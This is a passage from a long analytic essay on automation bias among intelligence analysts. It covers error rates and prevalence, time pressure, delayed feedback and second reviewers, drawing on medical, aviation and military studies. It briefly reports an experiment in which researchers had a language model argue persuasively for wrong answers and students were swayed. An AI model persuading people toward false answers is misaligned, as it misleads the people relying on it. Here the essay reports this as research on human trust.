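Inexperienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues misjudged about 80% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. If all of those misjudgments came from following the suggestion, a 30% error rate produces 24 uncaught errors per 100 cases, and a 1% error rate produces 0.8. The radiologists might follow wrong suggestions more readily when they are rare, but even if they followed every one, a 1% error rate would produce only 1 uncaught error per 100 cases.

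People probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Checking then finds fewer errors in the same amount of time. If each check takes two minutes and always exposes an error when there is one, an analyst finds an error about every 7 minutes at a 30% error rate, and every 3 hours and 20 minutes at 1%. At the lower rate, her time may be better spent on something else. People also quit early when searching for rare cancers, and someone checking a long run of correct outputs may do the same. The complacency that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh observed also supports this expectation, although their volunteers became complacent with a system of constant low reliability too.

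Dratsch and colleagues used only one error rate, so their results cannot show how large this effect is.

Total harm falls as long as the error rate drops by a larger factor than the chance of following an error rises. A fall from 30% to 1% meets that condition unless people had been catching more than 29 of every 30 errors, but a small improvement may not. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and analysts follow 20% of its errors, which lets through 1 error per 100 cases. If a new version is wrong in 4% of cases, but analysts trust it enough to follow half its errors, they let through 2 per 100.

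The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, which is a serious weakness when targets are rare. In the last column of the first table, the software makes about 500 false flags and misses 0.1 launchers per 10,000 images. If an analyst accepts 2% of the false flags and opens none of the unflagged images, then in every 100,000 images she reports about 100 launchers that do not exist and misses one real one. That one miss could matter more than all the false reports. An agency therefore has to do the calculation separately for false flags and for misses, and decide how bad each kind of error would be.

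*Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* found that people made worse decisions when they knew how accurate the detection software was. The study used 200 mammograms, 12 of which showed cancer, and varied both the software's accuracy and whether people knew it. An accuracy figure can mislead even a careful reader, because "95% accurate" sounds like the chance that a given flag is correct, and when targets are rare that chance can be much lower.

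### Prevalence in intelligence work

A screening programme knows roughly how many cancers to expect, because cancer registries record the ones it missed. An intelligence agency often has no comparable record of the targets it missed. If launchers appear in between 0.01% and 0.5% of its images, then between 0.2% and 8% of the flags in the first table are correct, and the agency can't narrow that range.

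It also cannot work out the prevalence by counting flags. The software would raise about 500 flags per 10,000 images if there were no launchers, and about 540 if there were 50. A drop in specificity from 95% to 94.5% would add 50 false flags, more than the roughly 40 flags added by the launchers. Snow, a new camera or an unfamiliar type of truck could easily cause a drop that large.

Prevalence also changes suddenly in intelligence work, which it seldom does in screening. Suppose that in a crisis an army moves its launchers out of their shelters, so that they appear in 1% of images instead of 0.01%. The positive predictive value of a flag rises from 0.2% to about 15%. The software and its display stay the same, so an analyst who has spent a year dismissing flags sees no sign on her screen that she now has to take them seriously.

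It is unclear how quickly the analyst would adjust. The Swedish radiologists apparently adjusted within one set of mammograms, though nobody told them that cancer was common in it. However, Evans and colleagues mention laboratory work in which a burst of frequent targets changed how people searched for rare ones afterwards, so habits formed at one prevalence can persist for a while after it changes. The analyst may therefore miss launchers in the first hours of a crisis and report too many after it ends. But she will have heard about the crisis, which might prompt her to adjust before she sees any change in the images.

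Agencies also raise prevalence deliberately by pointing satellites at places they already suspect. If one image in ten from the suspected sites contains a launcher, two-thirds of the flags there are real. This resembles a clinic for patients whose doctors have already found a lump, where it makes sense to take flags more seriously. But the figure of one in ten is an intelligence judgment. If launchers are no more common at those sites than elsewhere, 0.2% of the flags are real, and an analyst who believes she is looking at likely launch sites will be inclined to accept false ones. Her reports could then strengthen the agency's original suspicion.

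Directed collection also affects how analysts read the other images. Some hospitals are considering software that sorts mammograms into high-risk and low-risk lists, and the Swedish researchers expect radiologists to require stronger evidence before recalling women from the low-risk list. Analysts assigned to unsuspected sites would probably also require stronger evidence before reporting a launcher. They would then be more likely to miss a launcher there than an identical-looking one at a suspected site.

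The low-prevalence effect probably carries over to imagery analysis. Experiments have found it in students, game players and practising radiologists, and in searches for tools, letters and tumours. CREST's *detecting rare targets*, a guide from a British centre for security research, also warns that people searching for threats look less persistently when targets are rare, and may look straight at one without recognising it. None of these experiments used intelligence analysts, so the 18-point difference that Evans and colleagues found is not an estimate for an imagery office.

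Rarity could have the opposite effect on some judgments. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts the low-prevalence effect with a tendency for people to widen their idea of a target as clear examples become scarce. An analyst who has seen no launchers for months might start to call ambiguous trucks suspicious. Cox also examines the role of feedback, which matters here because analysts often get little of it.

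The positive predictive value calculation applies exactly to any task in which an agency can count its cases, such as images, intercepts or shipping records. It is much less useful in all-source analysis, because an analyst who wants to say how rare coups are has to choose which cases to count. Coups are very rare across all countries and months, but much more common in countries whose generals have just rejected an election result. Each choice gives a different prevalence, and so a different probability that the same machine warning is correct. Hospitals face a milder version of this problem when they choose whether to compare a patient with all women or only with women her age, but they have records of thousands of similar patients to guide them.

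## Does time pressure work the same way?

In experiments, people usually give a decision aid somewhat more weight when a countdown leaves them only a few seconds to decide. It is less clear that they accept more of its errors. Most analysts have more time than that, so only some of these results apply to their work.

Time pressure could make people check an automated aid's advice less and so follow more of it, whether right or wrong. Or it could make them rely on their first impressions and ignore the aid, so that they follow less of its advice, right or wrong.

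In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) give an explanation under which time pressure could either increase or decrease reliance on the machine. People start from an anchor, the first answer they have in mind, and adjust it as they think. In a hurry they stop adjusting sooner, so they should end up closer to whichever answer came first, the machine's or their own.

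Swaroop's team tested the effect of time pressure with logic puzzles in which lay people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. In an experiment with 316 people, those working against timers over-relied on advice more when it came before their own answer than in the other conditions, including when it came afterwards. This difference did not appear without timers. The team also cites research on advice given after a first answer, in which time pressure raised or lowered reliance depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

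### How often people follow wrong advice, and how far

To measure the effect of time, an experiment has to vary it and keep everything else the same. The West Point experiment, with its limits of 7 and 10 seconds, and Nitzl's, with a fixed 30 minutes, did not do this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did, with 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system, which was very accurate on about half the images and made many errors on the rest. In each round they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

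One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. Experts gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But their errors in these cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it.

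The difference in size is weak evidence because it rests on 19 cases per condition, and the errors varied so widely that chance could easily have produced it. Also, no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the changed answers may reflect ordinary inconsistency in a task on which experts often disagree.

The result for all the images is firmer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. At those averages, an analyst who counted 40 aircraft on an airfield when her software counted 80 would report about 59 without time pressure and about 62 with it.

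Giving the AI more weight when hurried may have been sensible, because the experts were less accurate then. Working alone, they were 15.3 points from the truth with the countdown and 13.6 without it. However, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that the experts also relied on the AI more with the countdown in cases where it misled them (0.65 compared with 0.58).

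The size of an error matters little for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher, but much more when an analyst estimates a number or a probability. A hurried analyst might accept a wrong forecast no more often than an unhurried colleague, but raise her estimate from 30% to 80% where he raises his from 30% to 60%.

### When hurried people agree with the machine more

A newer experiment shows that a rise in agreement can easily mislead. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 lay people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and gave an answer. They then saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer.

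People changed their first answer in 17.7% of trials after a 2-second view and 14.8% after a 10-second view. But those who had only 2 seconds also made more mistakes on their own, and so disagreed with the system more often. The published averages imply that about 37% of first answers were wrong after 2 seconds and 32% after 10. On a rough calculation, people in both conditions changed their answer in a little under half of the cases where they disagreed with the system. An agency whose analysts accept more of a tool's output during a crisis therefore can't conclude that they have become less critical of it, because their own first judgments may have got worse.

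When the system was wrong, its advice lowered people's accuracy by 44% after a 2-second view and 31% after a 10-second view. The difference was not statistically significant, but each participant saw only two wrong decisions at each viewing time, so the study could have missed a real increase in harm under time pressure. People's confidence in their first answer had a clearer effect. When the system was wrong, people who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for people who had been definite.

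In another experiment, time pressure made people perform worse but didn't make them rely more on the aid. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to look for a gun or knife in an X-ray of a bag. For half the bags, an aid with 85% accuracy showed its result first. Participants used a mouse to uncover each image a piece at a time, so the researchers could measure how much of it they searched.

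Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5, mainly because hurried participants missed more weapons. They also searched less of the bags that had no weapon. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with and without the aid. Participants had little reason to rely on this aid, since they were right 88% of the time without it and 86% with it. Some misses may also have been unfinished searches, because running out of time counted as an answer of "no threat".

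Hurried participants did rely on their expectations. Most weapons appeared in one quarter of the image. With 5 seconds, participants were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere. With 10 seconds, there was no difference. An imagery analyst in a hurry might likewise check only the usual parking places and miss a launcher under the trees.

Time pressure can even improve results if the aid is better than the person using it. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier research in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did as well as it or better. Rieger and Manzey tested a simulated medical search in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*. According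 to Hua and colleagues, a highly reliable aid reduced the harm from time pressure in that study, although hurried people with the aid searched less of the image.

A military simulation also suggests that time pressure increases the use of automation. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions and tightened the schedule near the end. Participants then used the automation more often, but the researchers found no significant change in how they solved the problem. This does not show that participants became more biased, because people can ask for help more often without accepting more bad help.

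### Patriot and the USS *Vincennes*

Crews under stress in war have made both errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn and colleagues, compares two similar air-defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire without human input unless someone stops them.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. Two involved misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and an operator made a commission error by confirming an attack on a wrongly identified target.

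The Army's 2002 guidance warned that Patriot operators would have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile, and it made automatic engagement the default. Training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given operators further reason to trust the system. Time pressure therefore acted partly through rules and habits that existed before any target appeared. An operator who had learned to trust the system and react at once might have confirmed the target even with another minute to think.

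The crew of the *Vincennes* made the opposite error when they shot down an airliner that AEGIS had identified correctly, killing nearly 300 people. The system showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They expected an attack and interpreted the airliner as one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, there had been intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier.

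It is less certain that the crew distrusted the machine. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, so they may have misread it or never taken it in. Teaching a crew to trust its system more would not help with either problem.

The Navy, unlike the Army, taught its crews to put human judgment first. According to a 1991 training manual, the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty, and if time was short and no correct response came back, sailors were to assume that the contact was an enemy. The manual came after the 1988 shootdown and so did not cause it, but it illustrates the Navy's approach. The errors people make under stress may depend partly on what they have practised.

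Two disasters are not enough to isolate the effect of time pressure, however. The *Vincennes* crew was also in a battle. Kahn and colleagues do not analyze time constraints, noting only that such constraints can increase or reduce automation bias.

### Seconds, minutes, hours and weeks

How much pressure a deadline creates depends on how long the check takes. Without a time limit, people usually match faces in five or six seconds, so Hua's 10-second condition hardly hurried anyone. Pathologists normally estimate tumour cells at a glance, because counting them takes too long, so Rosbach's 10-second countdown may have left the experts most of their usual time. That could explain why they did not follow wrong advice more often under the countdown.

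A deadline hours away can be harder to meet than one ten seconds away if there is much more to check. Suppose a language model drafts an intelligence item with 40 claims, and tracing each one to its source takes 15 minutes. An analyst with four hours can trace 16 of them if she does nothing else. The other 24 will go out unchecked, however sceptical she is.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied pressure on this scale in *Offloading Score*. They gave 40 freelance software developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with AI tools of their choice. They used a language model to estimate the steps each developer would have needed without AI, then calculated the share of those steps that AI had saved. That share was 45% with one hour and 31% with four. Developers with one hour also reused the AI's output directly in 26% of their interactions with it, compared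 with 12% for those with four.

Pasting in code resembles accepting a paragraph of a machine-written draft, so the experiment is a useful comparison for an analyst writing to a daily deadline. But Padmakumar and colleagues assumed from earlier research that time pressure increases reliance, and used the experiment to check whether their new score would detect the increase. If the score had not risen, they could have concluded that it was faulty and kept their assumption. Older measures, such as the share of code that came from AI, did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers also did not measure how often developers accepted wrong output.

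| Time available | Example | What a person can check | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Identifying an aircraft at an air-defence post | One other display | Cockpit experiments and the countdowns used by Rosbach and colleagues, Hua and colleagues and Rieger and colleagues |
| Minutes | Reading a satellite image | The whole image, and perhaps an earlier one | Mammogram reading and prescribing |
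| Hours | Writing an item for a daily report | Some of the sources | Padmakumar and colleagues, and the trial of physicians with ChatGPT |
| Weeks | Writing a national estimate | Most of the sources, and new collection | No direct experiment |

The countdown results fit the first row best. For an analyst with a few minutes per image, the mammography experiments are a better guide. A slightly longer limit probably won't remove the bias, since Rosbach's experts switched to a wrong answer just as many times without a countdown.

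The physicians with ChatGPT had only minutes per case, but their task was closer to an analyst's than the developers' was, because they had to weigh evidence for several explanations. The mechanism behind their results probably also applies to drafting under a deadline. The trial didn't vary how much time physicians had, so its results can't be used to estimate how much an extra hour would help.

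An analyst with weeks to work should be better placed to catch a machine's mistakes. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which people with more time moved further from an AI's recommendation and closer to their own knowledge. But extra time helps only if she uses it to question the recommendation. If she starts from a machine's draft, she may spend three weeks gathering support for its main hypothesis. She can also be rushed at the end of a long deadline. If forty new intercepts arrive on the last afternoon, she may have time to read only the software's summary.

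### A long queue is a different kind of pressure

Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists feel pressure mainly from the number of cases waiting, and rarely from a countdown on a single case. The same is likely true of an imagery office. A countdown limits the time for every case, whereas someone with a queue can spend less time on one case and more on another. If she has a decision aid, its flags may determine which cases get less time.

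Suppose an analyst has eight hours to read 240 images, and software has flagged 20 of them. She spends five minutes on each flagged image, which leaves 104 seconds for each of the others. If the queue doubles to 480 images with 40 flags, and she still spends five minutes on each flagged image, she has 38 seconds for each of the rest. She handles the flagged images as she did before, but she is now much more likely to miss a launcher that the software missed. A supervisor who tested her only on flagged images, or on one image at a time, would not see the problem.

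Existing experiments provide little evidence about how strong this effect is. The simulator volunteers became complacent only when they had other tasks, which suggests that workload matters, but interruptions made no significant difference to the medical students who prescribed with faulty alerts. Neither experiment varied the length of a queue. In the luggage experiment, people with the aid stopped searching empty bags sooner than people without it, and a long queue would give them another reason to stop.

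The effects of time pressure may also outlast it. In a separate experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without a timer. Once they had worked with the timer, they behaved much the same without it. An analyst who learns to skim unflagged images during a crisis might keep skimming when the queue is short again, although a 20-minute experiment can't show whether the habit would last for days.

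## What happens to trust when the truth arrives late or never?

People learn how far to trust a decision aid partly by finding out when it was wrong. Analysts often find out years later or never, so their trust in a tool may depend mainly on its reputation and its performance in the first few weeks. Pilots and doctors usually learn more about their machines' mistakes, and some findings on automation bias in aviation and medicine depend on that feedback.

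### What it takes to learn when a machine is wrong

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman was known for documenting errors in intuitive judgment and Klein for studying experts who judge well, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that reliable signs point to what will happen, and the professional must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, unmistakable feedback.

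Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. Stock traders don't meet the first, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. The two conditions are not very controversial. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only in certain circumstances.

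Kahneman and Klein were writing about people's own judgments, but the same conditions plausibly apply to judging a machine. Suppose software mistakes snow-covered trucks for launchers. An analyst can learn to distrust the launchers it flags in winter if it makes this mistake consistently and she finds out what the vehicles were. If the supplier changes the software every month, its mistakes may not stay the same long enough for her to learn them. She also can't learn about a mistake, however consistent, if nobody ever identifies the vehicles.

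*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the second condition with language models. In the first two of its four experiments, psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment, but not in the second.

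Across the experiments, students who received feedback adopted a model's answer 67% of the time if the model had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two models were equally persuasive. Lack of feedback therefore made students too trusting of bad advice, and it also led them to turn down good advice that they would probably have accepted if they had known the model's record.

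Feedback did not make them well calibrated either. In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question the student had felt very unsure about. A model that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still persuaded 61% of students, though the researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance. An analyst is also most likely to consult a tool when she is unsure, so an occasional correction may not protect her. But these models produced arguments meant to persuade, which an image classifier does not, and five short conversations are weak evidence of how people behave after years with the same software.

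People can sometimes judge an adviser without learning the right answers. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people adjusted to the quality of human advisers without explicit feedback, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were. An analyst who speaks fluent Russian can tell when a machine translation from Russian is bad. But she can't judge translations from languages she doesn't know, which are the ones she most needs the tool for.

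### When pilots, radiologists and analysts learn the truth

| | What reveals the truth | How soon | What often stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Other instruments and the aircraft's response | Seconds or minutes | Small faults that never affect the flight |
| Radiologist | A biopsy, or a cancer that appears between screenings | Days to years | Whether a woman she cleared has a cancer without symptoms |
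| Imagery analyst | A clearer image, an informant or an inspection | Hours to years | What was in the images that nobody followed up |
| All-source analyst | Later events, defectors or opened archives | Weeks to decades | What a foreign leader intended, or would have done without a warning |

A pilot who follows a wrong instruction from the autopilot will often see the aircraft drift off course. Radiologists get slower and less complete feedback. If a radiologist recalls a woman for more tests and the biopsy finds no cancer, the hospital can tell the radiologist, but radiologists seldom learn whether everyone they cleared was free of cancer.

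Even when an analyst gets an answer, people may dispute it. For *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), outside experts checked Canadian intelligence analysts' numerical forecasts against what had happened. They could not settle the outcome of about 20% of the forecasts, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. A machine's claim that a government is "preparing to escalate" would have the same problem, and the analyst who accepted it may never find out whether it was true.

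These differences exist within intelligence work too. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who listed photo interpreters among the professions with real expertise and intelligence analysts among those with poor performance. The review is old and concerns people's unaided skill, but it supports treating imagery and all-source work separately.

Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals can be skilled at one part of their job and unskilled at another without noticing the boundary. Analysts may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Trust in a machine could similarly spread from one task to another. Suppose a system counts the aircraft at a base and also estimates whether the base is preparing for war. An analyst can check the counts every week. If she finds them accurate, she might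 trust the estimates too, although she has never learned whether any of them were right.

When analysts don't find out whether they were right, they learn from other people's reactions. Hepenstal and colleagues interviewed defence intelligence analysts, who described building expertise by defending their hypotheses to peers and finding out what their customers wanted. This teaches an analyst which arguments people find convincing. If her peers miss a machine's false claim and the customer likes the report, the analyst has been rewarded for accepting the error.

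### Ten correct answers out of 200

Suppose an analyst has used 200 outputs from an image classifier. She has later learned the truth about 10 of them, and all 10 were correct. If the classifier's error rate is *p*, the chance of 10 correct outputs in a row is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%, so 26% is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. By the usual statistical standard, she can't rule out that the classifier gets one image in four wrong. At that rate, about 50 of the outputs she has used would be wrong. If she had learned the truth about all 200 and every output had been correct, the upper bound would be about 1.5%.

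The 26% is an upper limit, and the real error rate could be much lower. But a classifier with a 10% error rate would still have about a one in three chance of getting 10 images in a row right, and on average it would be wrong on 19 of the 190 images she never checked.

She may still remember 200 outputs without a single mistake. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also saw ten correct answers before the first wrong suggestion. In an office that never discovers its tool's errors, a reassuring run of apparently correct answers can last for years.

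More experience improves the analyst's estimate of the error rate only slowly. If she continues to learn the truth about one output in 20, she will need 4,000 outputs to learn it about 200. By then, the supplier may have replaced the classifier, and the old version's record may be a poor guide to the new one. Independent tests could give her a much better estimate than her own experience, provided the test images resemble the ones she works with.

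The calculation assumes that the 10 known outputs are a random sample of the 200, which is unlikely. An agency can more easily confirm what a vehicle was if it stood in the open and several satellites photographed it. The classifier is probably also most accurate on those images. Its error rate on trucks under trees could then be above 26% even though all 10 confirmed answers were right.

### When only the flags get checked

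Suppose software searches 1,000 images for launchers and flags 50. The agency follows up every flag and finds 15 launchers and 35 other vehicles. It knows that 30% of the flags were correct, but it doesn't know how many launchers the software missed. Its records would be the same whether the images contained 15 launchers and the software found them all, or contained 30 and it missed half.

An analyst in this office regularly sees false flags and never sees a miss, so she learns to doubt the flags but not the unflagged images. Yet in the cockpit and clinical experiments, missing flags caused harm more consistently than false ones.

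Unjustified distrust can persist in the same way. If the office follows up only the flags that analysts believe, nobody will discover that a dismissed flag was correct. An analyst who wrongly thinks the software can't recognise a certain launcher will keep rejecting its correct identifications and will see no evidence that she is wrong.

Breast screening also has selective feedback, because doctors perform biopsies only when something looks suspicious. But a missed cancer may grow until the woman notices a lump, and a hospital can then recheck her earlier mammogram. In intelligence analysis, a launcher that nobody reported may drive away, and analysts may never learn that they missed it.

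Feedback can also be plentiful and misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he felt patients' tongues without washing his hands, which spread the infection from one patient to the next.

Something similar could happen when software flags a man as a possible courier for a militant group. The agency follows him and questions his relatives, and he flees the country. His flight looks like proof that the software was right, although an innocent man might also have fled. An adversary can also plant evidence that seems to confirm a wrong flag.

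### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Acting on a warning can destroy the evidence of whether it was right, because the response may prevent the attack. Suppose a system issues ten warnings of an attack, and eight are right about the enemy's plans. The government reinforces the border each time, which leads the enemy to call off six of the eight attacks, so only two of the ten warnings are followed by an attack. The system was right 80% of the time, but an analyst who counts attacks will think it was right 20% of the time and may start rejecting good warnings.

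Officials who are proud of their response could make the opposite mistake. If they assume that reinforcing the border prevented an attack whenever none came, they will count all ten warnings as correct, including the two that had no basis. The same events can lead one person to distrust the system and another to trust it completely. Only evidence about what the enemy had planned could show which warnings were correct.

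A pilot who climbs after a terrain warning also prevents the crash that the system predicted, but she can check a map afterward and see that the warning was right. A warning about a plan that the enemy then abandoned can be harder to confirm, because the only evidence of the plan may be a few people's memories.

### Canadian analysts who forecast well

Mandel and Barnes also provide the best evidence against a gloomy view of analysts. They scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. Each forecast had a numerical probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

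The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of their forecasts. The probabilities they gave differed from how often the events occurred by about 13 percentage points on average. Most of that gap came from too little confidence, so events they called likely happened even more often than they predicted. Their forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found very good calibration and some underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts, and did not find that easy topics were the main reason for these results.

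Mandel and Barnes observe that intelligence organisations seldom track the accuracy of their forecasts, so these analysts probably did well without systematic feedback. This counts against the view that analysts can't be well calibrated unless an agency tells them their results. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability may explain the analysts' performance, because they have to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and readers. The forecasts also looked no more than about a year ahead, whereas Kahneman and Klein's strongest doubts concern long-term political forecasting, so the two papers conflict less than they first appear to.

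*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports worse results from a survey of 1,894 national security officials, most of them from NATO countries and their partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. These were quick answers, while the Canadian forecasts came from reports that managers had reviewed, and many of Friedman's participants were military officers, not analysts. Friedman thinks a lack of feedback may be partly to blame for the overconfidence. He did not test this, but he did find that officials gave more accurate answers after spending two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. They had received no feedback on their own answers, so a general description of people's errors can partly substitute for personal experience.

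The Canadian study is good evidence that those analysts knew how far to trust their own forecasts, but it didn't test whether they could tell good machine advice from bad. An analyst knows which parts of her own argument are weak and how many sources she has read. When software gives her a probability of 80%, she may not know what it is based on or whether the software has handled a similar case.

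Her caution about her own judgment could even make her more dependent on the machine. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who were less sure of their first answer were easier to persuade, as were the less confident participants in Hua's face-matching experiment. The Canadian analysts were most underconfident about hard questions, and also more underconfident about important ones. If they behaved like the students, they might abandon sound judgments for a machine's on those questions. They might instead be as cautious about the machine as they were about themselves, but no experiment has tested which they would do.

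### Which medical and aviation results depend on feedback

The basic finding that people follow wrong advice does not depend on good feedback. Skitka's students and the medical students studied by Lyell and colleagues could check the aid at any time but still made many errors. The fact that analysts have a harder time getting the truth is no reason to expect them to make fewer.

In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment, volunteers stayed more alert when the system's reliability kept changing, which suggests that they could notice the change. An analyst's classifier might be excellent on desert images and poor on forest ones, but if she never learns which of its answers were wrong, that variation can't keep her alert, and she may become as complacent as she would with a tool whose reliability was constant.

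The protection that experience gave some radiologists may not extend to analysts either. Over 15 years, biopsies confirm or correct many of a radiologist's judgments, while an analyst may learn the truth about very few of hers. Experience did help the Canadian analysts, since senior ones were better than junior ones at telling what would happen from what would not. But it may have improved their understanding of the Middle East without making them any better at judging software.

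Algorithm aversion can also depend on feedback. The students with feedback lost trust in the bad model when they saw that it was wrong, and an analyst can lose trust only over errors she finds out about. These may be the absurd ones, such as labelling a football pitch as an airfield. She could abandon a good tool because of a few absurd mistakes and keep a worse one whose mistakes look plausible.

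Feedback matters most for the claim that a decision aid does more good than harm. Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial could compare sensitivities only because they could find out about missed cancers. An agency that can't find out about missed launchers may still have good reasons to use a tool, but the MASAI result is not evidence that its analysts miss fewer launchers with it.

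## Does a second reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

An agency that rarely learns whether its reports were true has to catch mistakes before the reports go out, mainly by having other people check them. A second person can catch some of the machine's mistakes. But two people who use the same software tend to make the same errors, and people often check less carefully when they know someone else is checking too. In several experiments, pairs did no better than one person alone.

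### When two people miss the same things

Suppose an analyst and her colleague search the same images for launchers, and each misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, the colleague is no more likely to miss a launcher that the analyst missed than one the analyst found. They both miss the same 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the launchers, so the colleague catches four out of five of the launchers the analyst missed.

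The result is worse if their misses are correlated. Let *q* be the chance that either of them misses a launcher, and count a miss as 1 and a find as 0. Each person's score has a variance of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.16 here. The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both miss, minus the *q*² that independence would give. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation, *ρ*:

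*ρ* = (chance that both miss − *q*²) / *q*(1 − *q*)

Rearranging this gives

chance that both miss = *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the chance that both people miss a launcher is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, three times what it would be if their misses were independent.

| Correlation between their misses | Launchers that both miss | Share of the analyst's misses that her colleague catches |
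|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Two people's misses can be correlated even if they never talk to each other, because some launchers are harder to find than others. Suppose a third of the launchers are under trees, and each person misses 60% of those and none of the ones in the open. Each still misses 20% overall. But they both miss the same 36% of the launchers under trees, which is 12% of all launchers, so the correlation between their misses is 0.5.

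Software can have the same effect by making some targets easier to miss than others. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers missed 29% of certain cancers without the AI and 61% of the same cancers when the AI had left them unmarked. If two such readers missed cancers independently, both would miss about 8% without the AI and 37% with it. The pair's misses would more than quadruple, compared with a rough doubling for one reader. The figures for the pair are only calculations, since Taib and colleagues tested readers one at a time. Some of those cancers were probably harder to see than others, which would raise both figures.

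The effect of a second reviewer also depends on how an office combines the two reviewers' answers. If either reviewer can report a launcher, the pair misses fewer launchers but makes more false reports. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect.

### Sharing the job of watching a machine

Commercial aircraft carry two pilots partly so that one can notice what the other misses. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) tested whether a second person also protects against automation bias, using the same kind of simulated flight as the team's experiment comparing people with and without an aid. According to Skitka's NASA report, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map and worked through multiplication problems.

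Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either number. If two participants had each missed 1.85 of the six events independently, a pair would have missed about 0.6 of them. But the multiplication problems took up some of the co-pilots' attention, so two people with nothing else to do might perform better.

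The evidence from professional pilots is less useful. In a parallel NASA simulation, two-person crews also showed automation bias. However, no pilots flew alone, as Skitka points out, so the simulation could not show how much a second pilot helped.

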